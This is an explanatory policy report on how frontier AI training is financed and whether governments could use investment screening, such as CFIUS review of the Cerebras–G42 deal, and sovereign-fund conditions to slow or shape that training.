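# Capital and investment screening as levers on frontier AI training

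## How frontier AI training is paid for

Governments have many legal powers over the money that companies raise. They screen foreign investors for threats to national security, restrict what their own citizens may invest in abroad, supervise banks, make companies that sell shares to the public disclose their finances and risks, and sometimes buy shares themselves. Lawmakers wrote most of them without artificial intelligence in mind. These powers matter to AI policy because frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, need equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, and few earn enough to buy it. A government with power over whoever supplies the rest of the money may gain some influence over the developer.

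Training sets a model's internal numbers by passing very large amounts of data through it. The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The calculations run on specialised chips, either graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Engineers measure the size of the data centres that house these chips in watts of electrical power, and the largest projects now exceed a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor.

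### Why the money comes first

A developer has to commit to buying chips and building data centres long before the model earns anything. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the wait at about half a year for a purchase of tens of thousands of chips, one to two years for a new data centre, and two to three years if the project is very large or needs its own power plant. Training, testing and selling the model come after that. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its sales were then running at less than $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Much richer companies also commit money years ahead. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026.

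One training run costs far less than the machines it runs on, because it uses them for only weeks or months. Afterwards, the same chips run experiments, train the next model or handle customers' requests. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, on 16,000 GPUs in 72 days.

Anthropic's latest lease allows a rough estimate of the equipment cost of a training run today. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic leases for five years. Spread evenly over the lease, that is $6.9 billion a year, so a run that occupied every machine for three months would account for about $1.7 billion. This excludes interest, electricity, salaries, failed attempts and buildings. Five data centre projects for the same programme borrowed $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts, or roughly $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The equipment and buildings together therefore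 cost something like $45 billion, and the run would use up about a twentieth of the equipment's price.

Restricting finance would not necessarily slow training immediately, because a developer that cannot enlarge its fleet of chips can still devote a larger share of it to training. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold each year in this way for another year or two, even as growth of the fleet slowed.

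### Where the money comes from

Large technology companies pay for frontier AI training mostly out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after its running costs. They use it for capital spending, which covers buildings, machines and other long-lived assets, and whatever remains is free cash flow. When free cash flow turns negative, a company has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell shares.

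Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into capital spending between July and September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of that spending has little to do with AI models. Amazon's plan, for example, includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Most of the money was still the companies' own. Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), so its own cash covered about 82% of it. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, so its own cash covered about 80% of its capital spending.

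| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Share that operating cash flow covered | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about 80% (twelve months to September) | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | about 82% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | all of its cash purchases | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | about 94% | $135–145 billion |

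The Amazon and Microsoft spending figures include finance leases, a form of hire purchase. Fitzgerald found that the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter alone, they spent about $26 billion more than they brought in. That total is the sum of company figures that 王 (2026) collected in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, though the companies define free cash flow differently. The credit rating agency S&P expects six large companies, these four plus Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

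Financial regulation affects cash flow less than any other source of training funds, because a company needs no consent from an investor or lender to spend its own earnings. Alphabet and Meta, which both train their own models, can fund training this way.

Developers without such earnings began with private share sales, in which an unlisted company issues new shares to investors it chooses, such as venture capital funds, technology companies or sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). The investors get part of the company and sometimes a board seat or access to its technical information, which is why governments screen such deals. The stakes have become very valuable. Amazon (2026) recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its investments in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone. These paper gains gave Anthropic no new cash, but a higher valuation lets a developer raise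 more money for the same stake.

In a public share offering, a company can sell shares to anyone but must make extensive disclosures. Alphabet, publicly traded since 2004, raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder. Its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show $12.4 billion of new shares.

Borrowing doesn't change who owns a company, but the company must pay interest and repay the debt on schedule. Financially strong companies sell bonds or notes, which are loans that investors can trade. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes in that same quarter. Weaker borrowers usually have to offer collateral, which is property the lender can seize if they default. The borrower is often a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one transaction and keeps its assets and debts separate from those of the firms behind it.

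Much of this lending now comes from private credit, meaning investment funds and insurers instead of banks. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin, expects the scale of AI investment to force companies to rely less on cash flow and more on debt, with private credit playing a rapidly growing role. Even Meta uses outside money in this way. It has committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Such obligations largely stay off a company's balance sheet. A later BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, calls them "shadow borrowing".

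Suppliers sometimes guarantee developers' debt instead of providing cash. Broadcom, which profits when developers install more TPUs, has promised to absorb part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of Anthropic's equipment debt if Anthropic stops paying. This promise, called a backstop, costs Broadcom nothing at the outset and lets Anthropic, a young company, borrow at a lower interest rate.

### Whether money is now the limit

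A capital constraint exists when a developer could get the chips, power and data for a larger training run but cannot raise the money. Complaints that computing capacity is scarce are weak evidence of such a constraint, since the shortage may arise because nobody will pay for more capacity or because nobody can build it quickly enough.

Earlier forecasts focused on physical limits. In 2024 Epoch AI examined power, chip manufacture, data and the unavoidable delays within a training run. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030, with power likely to be the first constraint and chips the next. Epoch AI mostly left aside whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. A year later it took up that question and expected investors to be cautious, funding a tenfold expansion and seeing what it earned before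 deciding on the next. It recalled the disbelief of investors and chipmakers in early 2024, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

By August 2026 Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's building programme, and it concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders had agreed to much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's sales jumped, so they were betting on future growth. They also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion.

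This is good evidence that a leading developer could borrow several times its annual sales, but weaker evidence about the next, larger round, because Anthropic is one unusually successful company and most of the equipment loan depended on Broadcom's credit. Broadcom and the lenders Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the price of the first gigawatt, the equipment alone would cost about $690 billion. Epoch AI reasons that a record of punctual payments will attract more lenders. This is plausible but assumes that the developers' sales keep growing and that suppliers can back ever larger debts.

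Microsoft's accounts point to a physical limit on spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter of 2026 because outside firms delivered data centre capacity late, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow that quarter but could not spend its whole budget. Amazon's case is harder to interpret because it faced both a shortage of capacity and rising prices for scarce parts. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in the summer that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet the year's demand, and gave higher memory chip prices as the main reason for raising the budget from $200 billion.

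*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, partner content published by The Information, draws on a panel with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three rent out computing capacity and borrow heavily to build it, so they gain if lenders and policymakers come to see finance as the problem. The executives' remarks are milder than the headline. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets "will always have money" for projects whose customers have strong credit ratings. Charles Fisher of Lambda said the difficulty can be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because customers want capacity sooner than builders can finish it.

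A contributor to the magazine Palladium made a more careful version of the case in July 2026, arguing that capital is abundant but projects that cautious investors can safely fund are scarce. Chips lose value fast, a data centre often has only one tenant, and lawyers negotiate each deal from scratch. The essay cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the world will spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres through 2028, of which the largest technology companies can pay only half.

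The essay's main example is a campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to add nearly a gigawatt to the original 1.2 gigawatts, although financing for the expansion was already in place. The deal failed when OpenAI revised its forecasts, which the essay describes in one passage as forecasts of cash flow and in others as forecasts of demand. Abilene shows a capital constraint only if OpenAI expected to run short of cash, rather than to need less computing power there.

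Lenders and shareholders distinguish sharply between companies. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Bank of America's view that Oracle, unlike its larger rivals, would have negative free cash flow until 2029 and had little room for more debt. Investors have since shown impatience with Alphabet, a much stronger company, whose shares fell almost 13% on the day after its October 2026 results, the worst trading day in its history. The fall may make outside money more expensive for Alphabet, but it does not show that such funding has run out, since the company sold $41 billion of notes and shares in the preceding quarter.

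On balance, power, buildings and chips limit the best-placed developers, but money does not yet. It already limits some of the weaker companies that build for them. This could change quickly, because the largest spenders have only just begun to need outside money and lenders are counting on sales continuing to grow.

### What a financial lever could be for

A government might use its powers over capital to slow training, to change who controls it and on what terms, or to learn what developers plan. Those powers would need to do very different things for each aim.

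Slowing training is the most demanding aim. The government has to block enough money that the developer cannot build the fleet it wants, and prevent substitution, where the developer replaces the blocked money with money from another source. As long as developers can choose among shareholders, bond buyers, private lenders, suppliers and rich technology companies, closing one source mostly raises the price of the rest.

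A higher price for capital can be enough to change who controls a developer or what terms it accepts. An investor might have to give up a board seat, or a developer might have to accept security rules as a condition of a loan. The developer will agree if refusing would cost it more. If Anthropic's $24 billion of debt at 5.75% had carried the 8.5% that unprotected lenders charged, its interest would have risen by about $660 million a year. Anthropic would have done better to accept a condition on the cheaper debt that cost it less than that, unless another lender offered the same rate without the condition. An extra $660 million a year gives modest leverage over a company whose sales were running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026.

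Financial disclosures can reveal what developers plan even when money is not scarce, because lenders and shareholders want to know what they are paying for. Epoch AI used such disclosures to list the five data centre sites in Anthropic's programme, the capacity and debt of each, and a schedule under which lenders will have paid out about $24 billion for equipment by summer 2027. A regulator with the right to demand documents could learn more. However, financial documents describe the machines, and lenders have little reason to ask which models the developer will train on them or how it will test those models for danger.

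## Cerebras and G42: how the United States reviews foreign investment

Cerebras Systems, a Californian company, makes AI chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. In September 2024 it filed to go public. Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025) put its revenue over the previous year at $206 million. More than 80% of Cerebras's revenue came from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). G42 had also agreed to buy more than 22 million Cerebras shares for $335 million by April 2025.

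The two companies had filed notice of this purchase with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. US officials worried about G42's links with China. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) describes close ties between G42 and the Chinese technology company Huawei. G42 had to cut those ties and sign a national security agreement with the US government before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it.

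GovConExec reports that Cerebras had hoped for clearance by October 2024 and that its executives intended to take the company public once they had it. Clearance came at the end of March 2025.

### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS works under section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Treasury chairs it, and the other permanent voting members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and the White House trade and science offices. CFIUS can review deals that could put a US business under foreign control, certain smaller foreign stakes in sensitive businesses, and some foreign purchases of land near ports and military sites.

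eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* sets no percentage threshold for control. It defines control as the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets, approving the budget or dismissing senior managers, whether or not the investor uses that power. In the regulation's examples, a foreign fund with 7% of the votes controls a company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, but an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders.

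Congress added the smaller stakes in 2018. They matter only in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Under U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565* (2018), a stake in such a business comes within scope if it gives the foreign investor any one of these rights:

- access to important technical information that is not public
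- a seat or observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate a director
- a say, other than through voting shares, in decisions about the company's critical technologies, sensitive data or critical infrastructure

A 4% stake with a board observer seat is enough to bring a deal into scope for CFIUS review. An investor can see the company's accounts without bringing the deal into scope, because financial results do not count as technical information. Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can qualify for an exemption from this part of the rules, but CFIUS can still review deals that give them control.

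"Critical technologies" are largely the items on US export control lists, so a company that develops AI models qualifies if it makes something on those lists. It could also qualify through the personal data it holds.

Cerebras and G42 tried to take their deal out of scope by switching from voting to non-voting shares. They had already notified CFIUS of the sale, and they asked to withdraw the notice because, NBC Miami reports, they did not believe CFIUS had jurisdiction over non-voting securities. That view is too broad as a general reading of the law. None of the three rights depends on a vote, so an investor with non-voting shares and access to secret chip designs would still come within scope. Non-voting shares can also become voting shares. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a non-voting class of stock in which each share converts into one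 voting share. CFIUS can take those future votes into account, especially if conversion is close or the investor can choose when it happens. The statute also covers any arrangement that the parties design to evade review.

A case stays open until CFIUS approves a written request to withdraw the notice, and CFIUS was still considering the companies' request six months after they made it.

Most filings are voluntary, as this one was. Companies file because clearance normally protects a deal from being reopened, whereas CFIUS can call in an unreviewed deal at any time, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing at least 30 days before the deal closes in two situations. The first is when the US company would need an export licence to send its critical technology to the investor. The second is when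 an investor buys at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor.

States often invest through chains of companies, so the regulations specify how to calculate a state's indirect share. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* gives the example of a state that owns 75% of company B, which in turn owns part of company A, the investor. If B owns 51% of A, it is A's parent, and the rules treat the state as holding 75% of A. If B owns 49%, the rules multiply the two shares, which gives the state only 36.75%. A has to file in the first case but not in the second. For an investment fund, the rules count only the state's share of the general partner, the firm that runs the fund, regardless of how much of the money the state supplied. A state-owned investor could therefore avoid the government test by buying 24% of a developer,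 or by supplying nearly all the money in a fund that somebody else manages, though the export licence test might still apply.

### From filing to decision

The parties can submit a full notice or a shorter form called a declaration. The table combines the time limits with the numbers for 2025 from CFIUS's latest annual report.

| Stage | Time limit | Cases filed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | 140, of which CFIUS cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36 |
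| Review of a full notice | 45 days | 207 |
| Investigation | 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | 114, including 8 with the extra 15 days |
| President's decision | 15 days | 2 |

A case that went through every stage of the full process would take 120 days. Companies that need longer usually withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51. The clock also stops during government shutdowns, when agencies have no funding. Not counting shutdown days, CFIUS still cleared 67% of all cases within the first 30 or 45 days.

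When CFIUS finds a risk, it normally tries to negotiate a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions under which the deal can go ahead. It cleared 15 of the 2025 notices this way. Conditions that year included limits on sharing technical information, separate computer networks, a requirement to keep certain facilities in the United States, and government-approved security officers or directors. Agencies enforce the terms through audits, inspections and fines. They made 40 site visits in 2025 and were monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of the year.

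If no conditions would be enough, the companies can abandon the deal or let it go to the president, who can block it or order a buyer to sell what it has already bought. Companies abandoned seven deals filed in 2025 because CFIUS saw no adequate conditions or because they rejected the ones it proposed. Those seven and the two presidential orders make nine blocked deals, about 4% of notices. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that the number had risen, possibly because companies filed more sensitive deals. Presidents issued only nine decisions from 2016 to 2025, so most of CFIUS's power lies in negotiation before a case reaches the president. Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* describes a recent case in which the government had to go to court to enforce an order.

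### What the review changed at Cerebras

Cerebras announced on 31 March 2025 that it had resolved all open issues with CFIUS. The law bars the committee from disclosing what companies tell it, so outsiders cannot see how it weighed G42's past links with Huawei against the loss of the voting rights.

After clearance, Cerebras raised $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and withdrew its listing application on 3 October 2025. By December, G42 was no longer on Cerebras's list of investors but was still its biggest customer, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). Cerebras filed again in April 2026. In early May, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026) reported an offering of 28 million shares at up to $125. A week later, the company raised this to 30 million shares at up to $160,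 or as much as $4.8 billion. A later Cerebras prospectus covers open-market sales by existing shareholders.

The review therefore delayed the listing by about six months. CFIUS is harder to blame for the following year of delay, because Cerebras had clearance by then and chose to raise money privately. Semafor, citing Reuters, however, attributes the delays to the G42 relationship.

The delay did not leave Cerebras short of money. The company substituted a private round for the 2024 listing, and that round alone raised more than the roughly $800 million that Renaissance Capital had expected from the listing. Revenue also rose, from $290.3 million in 2024 to $510.0 million in 2025. But Cerebras was raising money when investors were eager to own AI chip companies. A weaker company, or Cerebras in a bad market, might have suffered much more from losing six months.

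The review also did almost nothing to reduce Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi. Quartr's *Registration filing* summary shows that 62% of Cerebras's 2025 revenue came from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, and 24% from G42. Together they paid Cerebras about $439 million that year, considerably more than G42 had planned to invest. CFIUS has no jurisdiction over sales like these. The regulations give the example of a foreign company that contracts to buy a US manufacturer's entire annual output of armoured personnel carriers, which they place outside CFIUS's jurisdiction because the buyer acquires products and no part of the business. Export controls govern whether Cerebras can ship its chips to the Gulf.

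### Whether CFIUS could be used to slow training

To use this power to slow the training of frontier models, a president would first need a particular transaction involving a foreign investor. The law then requires the president to find credible evidence that the investor might do something that threatens national security, and to find that other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat. Abdelhady sets out these two requirements for an earlier dispute in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*.

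People who want slower training are usually worried about a different danger, which is what the model can do. A model with dangerous capabilities is just as dangerous when all of its developer's shareholders are American, and evidence of those capabilities would not show whether an investor poses a risk. CFIUS also never reviews most of the money described in the previous section, including Alphabet's and Meta's own earnings, American venture capital and bonds sold to American insurers.

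Mitigation agreements have the same limit, because their terms must address a risk that results from the transaction. CFIUS could reasonably require a developer to keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from a foreign shareholder, but it would struggle to justify requiring safety tests before every large training run. Even if it could, the requirement would bind only a developer with a foreign deal under review and not richer competitors without one, so CFIUS is a poor instrument for general safety rules.

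In practice the legal limits are looser than this suggests. The statute lets the president or CFIUS consider any other factor they find appropriate, and courts cannot review the president's findings, although a federal appeals court held in 2014 that companies can challenge an unfair procedure. The government can also attach broad conditions to a deal, as it did when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June after a new review. In return, the companies promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028 and gave the government a special share with a veto over some plant closures and other business decisions. These terms went well beyond controlling what a Japanese owner might learn or do in secret. A president could try to attach similarly broad terms to a foreign investment in an AI developer.

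The steel companies accepted because the deal was very valuable to them and they had no equally good way to complete it without the government. An AI developer facing a condition that would slow its training can avoid it more easily, by dropping the foreign investor. Losing that investor may matter little if several others are willing to invest. It would matter much more to a developer that relied on sovereign wealth funds, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX, for a big part of its next funding round.

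The Nippon conditions were also meant to increase the company's investment and production. The statute lists a deal's effect on American technological leadership among the factors for CFIUS to consider, and an attempt to hold back American developers would conflict with that factor.

### What stays outside the review

A foreign investor can own a sizable stake in an AI company without CFIUS having the authority to review the purchase. A minority stake is out of scope if it gives no control and none of the three rights, even in a business that makes critical technology. The regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301* and the provisions that follow it, give the example of a foreign company that buys 7% of such a business on the open market solely as a passive investment. A stock market listing makes such purchases easy, but it can also make them harmless to security. At Cerebras,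 one class of stock was due to hold about 99.2% of the votes after the 2026 offering, so even a foreign investor who bought every share on sale would have had less than 1% of the votes.

Foreign money can also enter through American funds. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* allows a foreign investor to sit on a fund's advisory board without bringing the fund's investments into the scope of review. This applies only if the fund's manager is not foreign and the investor has no control over investment decisions and no access to the technical information of the companies in the fund.

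Loans are a bigger gap for AI because so much data centre construction now depends on debt. A foreign bank's loan to a US developer, secured by the developer's assets, is not by itself within CFIUS's jurisdiction, but it can be if it comes with rights more typical of shares, such as a board seat or a share of profits. Without such rights, CFIUS will look at the loan only when a default or similar event creates a significant chance that the lender will take over the business or gain one of the three rights. A foreign company that builds its own data centre in the United States is normally outside the review too, because it is creating a business rather than buying one, though CFIUS might still be able to review the land purchase.

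Investing through a company in the Cayman Islands can make it hard to see who the investor is, although the rules still apply because they cover indirect investments. ProPublica reported in March 2025 that SpaceX, the rocket company and military contractor, had allowed Chinese investors to buy shares if the money came through the Cayman Islands or another offshore centre. Its evidence was testimony in a Delaware lawsuit involving Leo Group, a Chinese company that had planned to put $50 million into SpaceX through an American-run fund. The plan collapsed after Leo disclosed it publicly. In October 2025 ProPublica reported further testimony from the same case that some Chinese investors had put money into SpaceX directly.

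Passive stakes need not be filed, so this does not establish that SpaceX or its investors broke the law. But it suggests that the government may not learn who owns part of a sensitive company until a lawsuit reveals it. CFIUS staff search for unreported deals using tips, press reports, intelligence and commercial databases. In 2025 they found thousands of possible cases, looked closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. They may have requested so few because few of the deals were worrying, or because they could not investigate most of them in depth. The annual report does not give enough detail to tell.

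### Current policy in Washington, and the British and European regimes

Current American policy is to attract more investment from allies. President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a memorandum of 21 February 2025, promised a fast track for investment in advanced technology from allied and partner countries, provided the investors keep their distance from China and other adversaries. It welcomed passive investment from all foreigners. It also told officials to stop using open-ended mitigation agreements and to prefer specific actions that a company can complete by a set date, which would rule out most kinds of continuing supervision of a developer.

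The memorandum was much tougher on China. It proposed tighter limits on Chinese investment in American technology and stronger CFIUS powers over newly built businesses. It also singled out AI as a field in which adversaries should have less access to American staff and operations. Separate rules cover American investment in China.

The Treasury began testing the fast track in 2025 through its Known Investor pilot. The pilot collects detailed information about foreign investors before they have a deal to file, so that officials do not have to start over each time. This would most help investors who file often, including those from the Gulf. When each deal is counted once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada were the leading sources of notices in 2025. Mitigation has also declined, which Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes partly to the funding lapses, while noting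 that it fits the policy's aim of speeding up investment. Using CFIUS to restrict capital for AI training would mean reversing this direction for allies, the foreign investors most likely to be funding American developers.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 reaches further in one respect, because it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Buyers must get approval before they take more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, and ministers can call in other deals for review up to five years later if the buyer gains material influence. The original AI category covers only AI used to identify or track people and objects, for advanced robotics or for cyber security, so a developer of general-purpose models falls within it only if its work includes one of those uses. In the European Union, each member state screens investments and makes the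 final decision, though the European Commission can give an opinion. A revision that EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 requires every member state to have a screening system that covers AI. Both regimes apply only to acquisitions and investments, so neither gives a government power over a developer that trains its models with its own earnings.

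## Abu Dhabi's MGX: conditions on sovereign wealth funds

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven United Arab Emirates (UAE), owns MGX, an investment company that has put money into three competing American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Abu Dhabi conceived the company in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its founding partners are Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund with $385 billion, and G42, the Cerebras customer. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026).

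MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in 2024 (Akin, *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX’s 2024 Year-End Board Meeting*). It invested in OpenAI again in 2025, at a $300 billion valuation (The National, *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*, 2025). The rounds MGX joined in 2026 were much larger. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists the dates and totals of the four private ones.

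| Date | Developer | Whole round | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | investor |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | co-leader |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | co-leader |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | investor |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (stock market listing) | $81.3 billion | bought more shares |

MGX already owned a stake in Anthropic before February. Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency, calls that month's purchase a follow-on investment. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading.

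MGX also manages money from outside investors. In the summer of 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund, $4 billion above its target, with commitments from regional sovereign wealth funds, foreign pension funds and other large institutions. Dina describes this as the first time Abu Dhabi relied on outside investors for such a fund. Their share is not public. MGX is still a state investor, because it is state-owned and chooses what to buy.

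The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a $524 billion sovereign wealth fund, has also invested in Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic named QIA a "significant" investor in its $13 billion round in September 2025, at a $183 billion valuation. QIA then joined Anthropic's $30 billion and $65 billion rounds, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

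### How much of the money came from the Gulf

The published figures are for whole rounds, so they allow only rough estimates of what each Gulf fund paid. MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. The four private rounds it joined in 2026 raised $237 billion, so a full year's budget would have covered about 4% of the total. The new fund lets MGX spend more than it had planned, but it also buys data centres, chip companies and much else.

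MGX's gain on Anthropic puts an upper limit on how much it invested in the February round. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put Anthropic's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, 4.6 times the February valuation of $380 billion. Allowing for the new shares sold in May and November, each dollar invested in February had grown to about four dollars, a gain of three. Even if MGX's whole $20 billion gain came from that round, it would have put in about $6.7 billion, or 22% of the money raised. The true share must be lower, because MGX's other purchases had also gained value.

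The limit is tighter at OpenAI, where Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank had committed $110 billion of the $122 billion round by the end of February, leaving at most $12 billion for MGX and everyone else. If QIA invested about as much as MGX, the two funds together probably supplied less than a tenth of the money in the four rounds. Their money was useful, but the developers could probably have completed the rounds without it.

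### Conditions on a fund's access

A host government can admit a sovereign wealth fund on condition that it stays a passive investor, and CFIUS rules on small stakes already encourage this in the United States. Host governments have long worried that foreign states would use their shareholdings for political ends. In 2008 a group of sovereign wealth funds responded with the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary rules under which funds should invest on economic and financial grounds and publicly disclose any other considerations.

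A developer can limit its investors' influence through its share structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. A founder-owned company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so MGX could not outvote the founders on those matters however many ordinary shares it bought. The shares that go mainly to strategic business partners carry no ordinary votes.

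These protections also make it harder for a fund to impose safety terms. If MGX could approve Anthropic's large training runs, it would have a say in decisions about the company's technology, and its stake might no longer count as passive. A term that the developer fulfils once, before the money arrives, would be less likely to affect the stake's status. For example, the fund could require the developer to publish the results of an outside safety test.

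### Conditions on a developer's conduct

No sovereign wealth fund is publicly known to have made an AI investment conditional on safety tests or a limit on training. MGX said the May round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" at Anthropic, alongside more computing capacity. This statement describes how Anthropic would spend the money but does not let MGX withhold funds if Anthropic spends less on safety. Funds may have negotiated private terms, but other developers would feel no pressure to match a condition they didn't know about.

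Investors have used conditions to change a frontier developer in other ways. In OpenAI's 2024 round, investors reportedly secured the right to ask for their money back if the nonprofit-controlled company did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led the $40 billion round of 2025, could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The conditions made delay financially risky, but OpenAI's managers also wanted the change, and they would have been much less willing to accept a limit on training.

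Norway has the best documented system for making a state's investments depend on companies' conduct. Its Government Pension Fund Global, worth about $2 trillion, excludes makers of certain products, including tobacco and nuclear weapons, and companies that earn 30% or more of their income from thermal coal. It can also exclude companies for conduct such as serious human rights abuses, severe environmental damage and gross corruption.

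An independent Council on Ethics investigates a company, gives it a chance to respond and then recommends exclusion or a period of observation. The board of Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, decides whether to follow the recommendation. It can also keep the shares and press the company to change. If it chooses exclusion, the bank sells the shares before announcing the decision, and the council publishes its reasons. The company can return to the fund once the grounds for exclusion no longer apply.

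A fund could adapt these rules to AI by excluding any developer that trains a model above a set compute threshold without outside safety tests. The Norwegian system suits this in one respect, because the council asks whether there is an unacceptable risk of future harm and need not wait for an accident. But the guidelines have no ground for exclusion specific to AI safety. The nearest is a general one for particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms.

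Exclusion would also have little effect on a developer's funding. When Norway's fund sells shares on the stock market, another investor buys them and the company's cash does not change. Refusing to buy new shares in a private funding round would have a larger effect, but the fund can buy unlisted shares only if the company's board has said it intends to list.

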